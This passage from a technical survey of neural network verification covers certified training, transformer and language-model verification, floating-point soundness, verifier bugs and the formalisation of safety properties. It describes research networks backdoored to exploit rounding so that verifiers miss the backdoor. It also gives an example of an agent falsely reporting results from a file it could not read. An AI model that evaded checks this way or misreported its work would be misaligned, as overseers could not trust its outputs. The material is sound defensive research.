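Developers can also change the network instead of the verifier. Certified training penalises loose bounds as well as wrong answers, which tends to produce networks whose outputs a verifier can bound tightly. One current method, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted sum of two losses for each training image, with weights chosen by the developer. The first is the loss on an altered image found by an attack, which tends to underestimate the worst-case loss in the box around the original image. The second is a guaranteed upper limit on the loss over that whole box, computed with interval arithmetic, and it tends to be too high.

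For a competition benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The "certified" column gives the share of images for which the network's label is correct and the verifier proved that it stays the same within ε:

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timeouts |
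|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Run one after another, those queries alone would take 35 days and produce no verdict.

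Even five percent is enough to leave open which network is more robust. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the verifier proved the standard network robust on 66.0 percent of the images, and that figure would rise to 72.6 percent if every timeout had ended in a proof. For the wide network, the range is 60.3 to 74.6 percent. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, with the standard network looking better only because the verifier settled more of its queries.

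The table also shows how much training matters. At ε = 8/255 each colour value can vary four times as much as at 2/255, yet there are far fewer timeouts. Training for the larger ε probably made the networks easier to bound. It also lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and more images are misclassified or have an adversarial example that an attack finds quickly. These images are easy to resolve but don't count as certified.

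The competition used 60 of these queries, 18 of which had timed out in the original runs. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33. Certified training allows proofs that would otherwise be infeasible, but at this level of accuracy the remaining queries are still too hard for the best tools.

### Transformers

A ReLU network multiplies each signal only by fixed weights, but a transformer also multiplies signals by each other. Its attention mechanism computes a "query" and a "key" for each token, which are lists of numbers, and multiplies them to decide how strongly one token affects another. If the input can vary, the query and the key can both vary, which makes their product a curved function. Splitting each neuron into its on and off cases then no longer guarantees a verdict.

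The competition includes two vision transformers that verifiers handle as whole networks. To make them easier to verify, their developers gave them only two or three layers with three attention heads each and simplified a normalisation step. The networks classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to be verified is local robustness to changes of up to 1/255 in each colour value. The developers removed queries that simple bounds could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. A fourth tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark offers little protection against wrong proofs because it leaves out nearly all queries with known counterexamples.

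*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents a way to tighten the bounds on these products. If a number q from a query and a number k from a key both lie between 0 and 1, then q·k is at most q and also at most k. An established method always uses the same one of these two bounds, say q. When q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, but this bound gives 0.9, while the other would give 0.1.

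Using the smaller of the two at every point would be better, but the result is not linear, and carrying both alternatives through every multiplication would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead write the smaller of the two as

min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k).

Verifiers already know how to handle a ReLU. As in α,β-CROWN, ReLU(q − k) is at least α·(q − k) for any α between 0 and 1, which gives the linear bound

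q·k ≤ (1 − α)·q + α·k.

Setting α = 0 gives the established bound and α = 1 gives the alternative. One version of the method, BuFFeT, picks between bounds with a simple rule based on the ranges of q and k. A slower version searches for the values of α that let it prove the most.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT, a sound but incomplete verification method, on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, with 140 robustness queries for each. The models include TinyBERT, a compact language model published in versions of about 15 and 67 million parameters. Each query allows any change of up to ε to the numbers that represent selected words. On most queries, BuFFeT's bounds were clearly tighter than those of the established method, but they took longer to compute.

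### Language models, one layer at a time

Researchers have so far verified small parts of models that generate text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

 

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a method for proving that a finding about one attention head on a single input also holds for all nearby inputs. In GPT-2's second layer, with changes of up to 0.001, the method certified 47.9 percent of 480 queries. CROWN, the bound propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds, certified 0.2 percent. The new method certifies more because it tracks how the values in different tokens depend on each other. Recording all these dependencies would take about 590,000 terms for each attention score, because the number grows with the square of the model's width (768). The method avoids this by computing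 the bounds directly from the formula for the score, which takes about a second per sample. It is sound but incomplete, and the queries cover only the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) covers larger models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Ladner and Althoff verify tools that researchers use to interpret these models. For example, a sparse autoencoder translates the numbers inside a layer into a short list of active "features" with readable labels, then approximately reconstructs the original numbers from that list. If the reconstruction is poor, the labels may not describe what the model computes. The property to verify is that the reconstruction error stays below δ in every coordinate.

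Ladner and Althoff build the input set by running paraphrases of a sentence through the model, recording the activations at one word in the chosen layer, and taking the smallest box that contains them. They then use CORA, a sound but incomplete verifier, to search for the smallest error bound δ it can prove. This took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the provable error grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds are not the only cause.

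A network with many parameters isn't always hard to verify. The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B maps 2,048 numbers to 131,072 features and back, which takes about 537 million weights, nearly four times as many as VGG16. The verifier can handle the autoencoder because it has only one hidden layer. After bounding that layer with linear functions, the verifier can multiply them with the weights to get one small matrix.

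Training for verifiability also helped here. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors, the provable error fell by about 90 percent. But the readable features remained fragile. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases.

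Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT (2026), in which Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen work towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that enclose all the values a computation could produce. Such enclosures can support sound proofs, but they do not by themselves make a verifier complete.

### Joining the pieces

Results on single layers would be much more useful if they could be combined into a proof about the whole model. In compositional verification, the verifier proves that the first block maps every allowed input into some set A, that the second block maps everything in A into a set B, and so on to the output. No single query has to include the whole network. Formal methods researchers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and NeuralSAT's developers have applied it to neural networks.

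Each set has to be simple enough to describe, but a simple set doesn't record how values are related. If A is a box, a compositional proof for the small network f can show only that f ≤ 2 over the unit square, the same bound that interval arithmetic gave, although the true maximum is 1. A more complicated A would solve the problem here, but an exact description is infeasible in a model with thousands of values per token.

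Ladner and Althoff propose a compositional proof for whole language models but have not yet completed one. The boxes they verified come from paraphrases, but a complete proof needs each box to contain everything that the previous block can provably produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the bounds at that layer, which could require larger boxes in later layers. Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computing time on each block or retraining blocks to produce smaller output sets.

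Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. In its simplest form, bound propagation stores a table of how each neuron depends on each input. For the first layer of VGG16, if every colour value in the image can vary, the table would hold about 480 billion numbers and take up nearly two terabytes. Tools can save most of this memory by using the regular structure of image networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques from the training of large models to split such tables across several graphics processors. This lets a verifier load larger networks, but does not reduce the number of branches the verifier may have to search.

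### The distance to frontier models

The companies that build the most capable models rarely publish the models' sizes. The largest models with public weights have around a trillion parameters, thousands of times as many as VGG16 and roughly ten million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition.

Those ratios are only a rough guide, for the same reasons that parameter counts are misleading elsewhere, but the other measures are not encouraging either. If a model represents each token by 10,000 numbers and a prompt has 1,000 tokens, letting all these numbers vary gives ten million free inputs. A large model also has dozens of layers, and each one multiplies uncertain values together, which loosens the bounds further. To write a 500-token answer, the model runs 500 times, and each run depends on the tokens chosen before it.

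A query can avoid some of this by fixing most of the prompt or covering only a small part of the model. But current verifiers do not scale to even the full GPT-2 network, so Ladner and Althoff worked on it one layer at a time.

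## When a certificate can be wrong

A certificate can be wrong even if the specification is exactly what its author meant. It describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds almost every result, so a certificate can be true of the exact network but not of the deployed one. The certificate also comes from a large program that can have bugs, so it can be false even of the exact network.

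### The same network on a machine that rounds

The network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), provably never exceeds 1 on the unit square. Suppose an imaginary computer keeps only three significant digits and rounds halves up. On the input (0.005, 1) it works as follows:

- It adds 0.005 and 1, stores the result 1.005 as 1.01, and subtracts 1. The first neuron gives 0.01.
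- It subtracts 0.005 from 1. The second neuron gives 0.995, with no rounding.
- It adds 0.01 and 0.995 and stores the result 1.005 as 1.01.

The output is above 1, although the proof is correct. If the computer instead subtracts 1 from x₂ before adding x₁, the first neuron gives 0.005 and the output is exactly 1. The two orders are algebraically equivalent, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, the usual file format for networks, does not specify such details.

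Real computers round much more finely. Mainstream machine learning libraries use 32-bit numbers by default, which carry about seven significant digits. But adding a small number to a large one can still leave the large one unchanged. The next number after 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 that the 32-bit format can store is 16,777,218, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. With 64-bit numbers it comes out as 1.

Rounding error seems to matter very little for networks that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied a certifier that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change. It certifies an input if, by that bound, no change to the input of size ε or less could erase the winning label's lead. The certifier computes with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, but the proof assumes that the network also computes without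 rounding. On three image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the test images found none at the values of ε normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

This certifier is incomplete, and its conservative bounds leave some slack that can absorb rounding errors. A complete verifier has less slack because it proves properties right up to the point where they fail.

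Murray then changed the MNIST classifier's weights to add 1,000,000 to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost entirely cancel. On a real machine, the large values cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within ε = 0.3 that the network labels differently. Using the same method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss cases.

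### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Attacks of this kind go back to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), in which Jia and Rinard showed how to find inputs that prove two verifiers unsound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity say in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.

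In 2021 Zombori and colleagues attacked complete verifiers with a network designed to cause numerical errors in the optimisation software that some of them rely on. When Szász and colleagues repeated the test, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues still wrongly passed the network, but β-CROWN, which used bound propagation in 64-bit arithmetic, did not.

Szász and colleagues went on to build networks that behave differently on different machines. They took an MNIST classifier with 98.11 percent accuracy and added a backdoor that changes its answers, plus a "detector" neuron that switches the backdoor on. One detector adds up a long list of numbers in which 1s sit between very large positive and negative values. Added from left to right, every 1 disappears and the sum is 0, which leaves the backdoor off. In many other orders some of the 1s survive and switch it on. The accuracy of this one network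 depended on the software library, the processor and the number of images in each batch:

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Every verifier caught this backdoor, because the exact sum is 15 and the network therefore misbehaves in exact arithmetic too. The dangerous networks are those that behave well in exact arithmetic. One detector built by Szász and colleagues computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and a result of 0 activates the backdoor. Verifiers that worked in 64-bit arithmetic missed it, although the network classifies only 0.11 percent of test images correctly when it runs with 32-bit numbers. Szász and colleagues reversed the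 trick for a verifier that used 32-bit numbers, and that verifier failed too. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none passed.

Two further networks misbehave only if the machine adds numbers in an unusual order. Six of the ten configurations missed the easier one, which misbehaved in one of the eight settings tried. All ten missed the harder one, but it didn't misbehave in any of the eight settings, so its failure is still theoretical.

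All these networks were deliberately sabotaged. Together with Murray's results on networks nobody had tampered with, they suggest that a developer who certifies a network trained in-house has little reason to worry about rounding at ordinary values of ε. Someone who relies on a certificate for a supplier's network has much more reason to worry, because the supplier may have chosen the weights to exploit rounding.

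### Proofs that allow for rounding

Many verifiers round lower limits down and upper limits up. This guarantees that the limits contain the exact output, but not that they contain the output another machine computes when it does the arithmetic in a different order.

If the deployed machine always uses the same known order of operations, precision and rounding, a verifier can follow the same steps, and the bounds it computes will hold for that machine. But graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard, and they prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it.

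Another approach is to widen the limits enough to cover every order. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) introduced GPUPoly, a verifier designed to do this, which needs twice the memory and more than twice the arithmetic. Szász and colleagues did not test GPUPoly, but they prove that a widening technique from the same source can still miss some results. The widening also reduces how much GPUPoly can certify. When Murray ran it with 32-bit numbers on five image classifiers, it certified almost nothing on four of them.

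Murray's solution adds a term for rounding error to the certifier's test. The winning label's lead must now exceed the most the outputs can change within ε plus the most rounding can change the result anywhere in that region. The new certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejects all the false certificates that Murray had found. It rejects few valid certificates, except on CIFAR-10. But it is still incomplete and covers only ReLU networks without convolutional layers. The machine-checked proof covers the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

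A few researchers instead write the network as a C program, which fixes the order of operations, and verify that program with general-purpose software verification tools.

### Bugs in the verifiers

A bug can make a verifier "prove" a false claim even about the exact network, and the error can be hard to notice. If one tool reports a proof, the others time out and no attack finds a counterexample, nobody can tell from those results whether the tool is better than the others or has a bug. This happened in the 2023 competition, when the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query about vision transformers. The organisers later traced the result to a problem with an external solver.

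Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, dealt with this by planting counterexamples in advance. They chose a random point near the edge of each box of inputs and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in the box. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the planted points that these failed to find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. They also mixed in ordinary queries so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

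The benchmark exposed errors in three well-known tools. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false claims as proved for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which treated neighbouring patches as if they never overlapped. The library's developers have since fixed the error, but until then, agreement between the two tools on such networks was not independent evidence. The 2023 version of Marabou also accepted false claims about transformers and one tanh network, and Zhou and colleagues report no confirmed cause.

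The SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks encode logical formulas, also has known answers, because its author generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. Each network has one output that shows whether the input satisfies the formula and another that is used to rule out inputs with values other than 0 or 1.

Ladner and colleagues counted these errors in the regular track of the 2026 competition:

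| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on dist_shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The count includes both false proofs and violations reported without a valid counterexample, and the totals do not separate the two. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. SobolBox is not claimed to be sound.

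The error count can also be too low. A false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the organisers are still considering whether to judge results against known answers where they exist. PyRAT and Vibecheck had error counts of zero. For Vibecheck, this shows only that no other tool found a counterexample to any of its 1,947 proofs, though that is encouraging for such a new tool.

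### Which counterexamples count

Rounding makes it awkward even to check a counterexample by running the network on it. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits of the specification, so a true claim could be judged false. For example, if x₂ may exceed its limit of 1 by 0.0001, then f(0.5, 1.0001) = 1.0002 counts as a counterexample to the true claim f ≤ 1.

In 2026 Ladner and colleagues therefore stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. They ran the network on each input submitted as a counterexample, using a fixed version of one program, and checked whether the output violated the output condition. If it did so without any tolerance, the counterexample was correct and could be used to refute another tool's proof. If it did so only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample could not be used to refute another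 tool's proof.

The rule makes verdicts reproducible, but the reference program also rounds its calculations. A counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in that program but invalid in exact arithmetic, which is what most proofs are about. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule of this kind can settle such cases independently of the software.

### Proofs that a small program can check

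When a property holds, a verifier normally reports only that it holds, so the user has to trust the whole tool. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier that also writes a proof, which a much simpler program, the checker, can test.

The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. At the end of each branch, some neurons have a fixed state and the remaining constraints are linear. The verifier has to show that no input satisfies them all. By Farkas' lemma, if linear inequalities have no common solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, and the proof stores the weights.

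Suppose the claim is that f stays below 1.1, so a counterexample would need f ≥ 1.1. Write y₂ for the output of the second neuron. The three cases from the first section give:

| Case | Inequalities, with weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | 1 × (y₂ ≤ 1) and 1 × (−y₂ ≤ −1.1) | 0 ≤ −0.1 |
| Both on | 2 × (x₂ ≤ 1) and 1 × (−2x₂ ≤ −2.1) | 0 ≤ −0.1 |
| First on, second off | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) and 1 × (−x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2.1) | 0 ≤ −0.1 |

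The last inequality in each row is f ≥ 1.1, written out for that case. The checker confirms that the cases cover both states of every split neuron and that each sum is a contradiction. It does not have to find the splits or the weights.

The bound y₂ ≤ 1 in the first row needs its own step because the second neuron is not split there. The neuron's input x₂ − x₁ is at most 1, so its ReLU output is also at most 1. *PICID* (2025) describes how proofs record such steps as lemmas, each with its starting bound and the bound that follows from it. *PICID* also feeds the proofs back into the search to learn which combinations of neuron states the verifier can skip.

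Sometimes the property is true, but the checker rejects the proof because of rounding errors in the weights. A slower solver can then redo just the failed branch and replace the rejected proof with its own.

The main drawback of proofs is their size. A search that ends in 100,000 branches, with 3,000 weights for each, would produce a proof of 300 million numbers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes parts that are not needed to derive the contradictions. Its best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. No method can keep every proof short unless NP equals co-NP. The competition's organisers do not yet ask for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

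### What remains to be trusted

A user who has a proof has to trust the checker instead of the verifier, as Cordeiro and colleagues put it in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou itself. It used rounded arithmetic and its code had not been proved correct, so its results were still open to doubt. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore presents a new checker, written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker comes with a proof that every certificate it accepts is valid. An earlier paper on the project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), notes that a more reliable checker tends to be slower.

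Developers can also prove the verifier's own code correct, which would cover every future query. The exact-fraction certifier that Murray tested has such a proof, but it is a small program. Cordeiro and colleagues consider such proofs usually infeasible for full verifiers, which are complex and optimised for speed. Researchers can still prove parts of them correct, as *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does for the partitioning component of the verifier VeRAPAk. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification that relies on the solver Z3.

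Even a perfect checker checks only the constraints it is given, so it can miss an error in translating the network file or the specification into those constraints. The proof format also depends on ReLUs splitting into linear cases, and the softmax in a transformer would need further rules. The constraints also assume exact arithmetic and uncorrupted weights, so a checker would accept a correct proof for the 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ network even though the deployed copy would get nearly every digit wrong.

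## Which behaviours of advanced models can be stated for a verifier

Even with a bug-free complete verifier that instantly answered any query about a large language model, someone would still have to write the query. A query must specify an exact set of inputs and an exact condition on the outputs, and most of what people want from a language model, such as honesty or refusing to help criminals, does not come in that form.

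The hard part of stating a model's behaviour for a verifier is describing which responses are acceptable. The model is already defined precisely enough. Once training has fixed the weights, it is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. To write a response, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

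### What a formal statement would need

| Behaviour | What the statement needs |
|---|---|
| A given password never appears in a response | A string match |
| Responses to a list of prompts start with a refusal token | The list and the token |
| Responses contain no insecure code | Rules that detect insecure code |
| Responses are never harmful | A model that judges harm |
| Reports about finished work match what happened | A log, and a way to compare it with the report |
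| The model never deceives its users | A formula for what the model believes and intends |

The password rule is the easiest to state, but no model can satisfy "never output the password" if the program samples from all tokens. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so any string that fits within the length limit has some chance of appearing. The specification has to limit the password's probability instead, or require the program always to pick the most probable token. A check for the exact string also misses a password written backwards.

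Running the model once on each prompt in a list gives the exact probability of the refusal token, so a list doesn't need a verifier. A verifier becomes useful when there are too many prompts to run, for example when any fifty tokens may follow each request. A rule about the refusal token is also weak, since a model can apologise first and then comply.

Most safety requirements need a judge to decide whether an output meets them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. Every evaluation therefore relies on a substitute test that a computer can carry out, such as a string match, a code analyser, a classifier or a second language model. If the judge is a network, a verifier can in principle treat it and the model as one larger network, as in the earlier example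 of a network that recognised stop signs, but the proof then covers only what the judge accepts.

Some forms of honesty fit this scheme. *FormalJudge* (2026) compares its method for overseeing AI agents with simpler judges, language models that read an agent's log and label it honest or deceptive. In one example given to such a judge, labelled "deceptive", the agent fails to open a PDF because a software library is missing, but still reports a 15 percent rise in revenue "based on the quarterly report". In another, labelled "honest", the agent admits that it could not read a file.

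These examples compare a claim with a record, and a formal rule could approximate that comparison. But the rule would treat an agent that confused two files the same as one that invented figures to hide a failure. It would also pass an agent that misled its user about something the record does not contain.

Deception in the ordinary sense depends on what the speaker believes and intends. To state it for a verifier, someone would have to define a model's beliefs and aims in terms of its weights and activations, and there is no agreed way to do this. Verifiers can already prove some statements about a model's internals. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, certifies which tokens an attention head weighs most, how much weight a chosen group of tokens receives and how widely the head spreads its attention, though none of these quantities is a belief or an aim. Researchers could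 train a small classifier to read beliefs from the activations, but that classifier would be another judge that can make errors.

### "Never helps with a dangerous request"

A natural way to formalise this rule is

for every prompt p in D, the probability that J(p, r) = 1 is at most δ.

Here D is a set of dangerous requests, r is the model's response to p, and J is a judge that returns 1 if r helps with the request. Every part of the formula only partly captures what it is meant to represent.

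If D is a list of requests, it omits the same requests reworded, translated or written in code. If a classifier defines D, the certificate does not cover the dangerous requests that the classifier misses. Making D the set of all prompts up to some length avoids both problems, but J then has to identify the dangerous requests. Even then, the rule does not catch a person who divides a dangerous project into ten harmless-looking questions and asks each in a separate conversation, because no single prompt and response breaks it.

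The response r depends on how the program samples tokens and when it stops. A certificate for responses of up to 500 tokens does not rule out a model that writes 500 tokens of warnings and then starts helping. A certificate for one sampling method does not cover another, and anyone who has the weights can change the method or retrain the model.

A model that gives harmful instructions in a rare language can still pass if the judge J misses them. If J flags a harmless history of chemical weapons, the verifier returns a counterexample that is correct for the formula but is not a real failure. A judge that is right about 99.9 percent of typical responses may still be wrong about the ones that matter, because "for every prompt" includes prompts that lead to unusual responses. Training the model against the same judge could make this worse by rewarding harmful responses that the judge misses.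 J's only input is also text, but how much a text actually helps a reader depends on what the reader already knows and whether the instructions work.

The limit δ cannot be zero, for the same reason that "never" failed for the password. With δ = 0.001, a person who submits the same request 1,000 times may have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful response.

Finally, a model that refuses everything satisfies the formula perfectly. The developer needs a second specification for usefulness, which requires another judge.

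Narrower rules have fewer gaps. Checking the rule "The response contains none of these 3,294 email addresses" requires no judgement about harm, and Wadhwa and colleagues use this test for leaks of private data. But a model can pass it and still reveal a home address.

### What text, sampling and tools add

A vocabulary of only 100 tokens allows 10²⁰ prompts of ten tokens, too many to test one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every prompt, because the only bad prompt could be the last one it tries. The paper concludes that practical verification needs input sets whose structure the verifier can exploit, such as all texts that match a pattern.

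A verifier that reads the weights can rule out many inputs at once, but its usual methods work on continuous ranges of numbers. For text, such a range contains points that do not correspond to any sentence, as in the safeNLP benchmark.

The output is also harder to handle than an image label. A specification for a classifier concerns one output N(x), but a language model defines a probability for every possible response, and there are as many responses of a given length as prompts. The probability of a response with tokens t₁ to tₙ is the product

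P(t₁ | p) · P(t₂ | p, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

so computing it takes one run of the model per token.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its environment. If a model can search the web or run commands, its next input includes whatever the tool returns, so a verifier needs a model of the environment, like the physics models in the proofs about aircraft and drones. Nobody has such a model of the web or of a company's computers and staff. The verifier could instead allow for every possible tool result, but these include web pages with the most effective malicious instructions anyone could write, and a useful agent would probably fail on some of them. Whether an action is harmful depends on the environment too. The same command to delete a folder may be routine on a test machine and disastrous on a live server.

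### Proofs about one prompt at a time

BEAVER computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response to a single prompt passes a fixed test, rather than proving a property for every prompt. It explores the tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished branch.

Suppose the first token is "No" with probability 0.7, "Sure" with probability 0.25 and something else with probability 0.05. BEAVER runs the model again after "No", and the response ends there with probability 0.9. The complete response "No" passes the test and has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the probability of passing is at least 0.63. BEAVER then runs the model after "Sure", where the response ends with probability 0.8. The complete response "Sure" fails the test and has probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the probability of passing is at most 0.8. These bounds take three runs of the model and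 hold whether or not the remaining responses pass.

If responses have a maximum length, the search eventually finds the exact probability, so the method is complete in principle for a single prompt. In practice it stops when every unfinished branch is very unlikely or the budget runs out.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far more than the networks in the benchmarks for complete verifiers have. They used 300 prompts per task, each of which combined a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as safe for a model if the model assigned a total probability of at least 90 percent to responses that passed, and as risky otherwise. In the toxicity task, where a classifier determined which responses passed, BEAVER proved Llama 3.3 70B risky on 279 prompts and safe on one. It proved Qwen3 4B risky on 54 and safe on 142. It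 left the other prompts undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

Wadhwa and colleagues also examined two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a coding task, when the draft code in the reasoning passed the security rules, BEAVER proved that the final answer was risky in 22 percent of cases for one model and 49 percent for the other. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

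These are proofs about large models, but they cover only responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the computation required grows with length. The definition of "safe" also allowed a failure rate of up to 10 percent. For larger sets of prompts, the guarantee is statistical. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the prompts in the email task's distribution are risky for each of the five models.

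*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower limits on the probability of a harmful response, even when that probability is extremely small. Such a limit can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt but, as Wadhwa and colleagues note, cannot prove that it is safe.

### Proofs built on an understanding of the model

To prove something about all prompts without running each one, researchers can try to find out how a model works and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to find the largest of four numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The goal was to prove a lower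 limit on accuracy, the share of inputs a model gets right.

Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Because attention takes a weighted average, a proof does not have to check every mixture of numbers. For example, the model is right on (5, 9, 2, 7) if it is right on all the simpler sequences with the same maximum and last number, such as (5, 9, 5, 7) and (2, 9, 2, 7).

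Proofs that use more of this understanding need less computation but guarantee less:

| Proof method | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify one part, with a careful error bound | about 2 million | 63.3% |
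| The same, with a cruder error bound | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second method saves a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The last row shows how easily a guarantee can collapse. Simplifying the description of a model introduces small errors. Unless the researchers know how these errors combine, the proof has to assume the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

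*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer that combine two reorderings of five objects. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The paper's proof method ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. Researchers can therefore also use proofs to test whether an explanation of a model is good enough.

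In both projects, researchers had to design the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers at once as a combination of "features". The proof follows the gap between the real activations and the crosscoder's description from layer to layer:

εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is an upper bound on the gap after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference, and tₗ is the new error the layer adds. If every layer could triple a difference, an initial error could grow by a factor of about 59,000 over ten layers.

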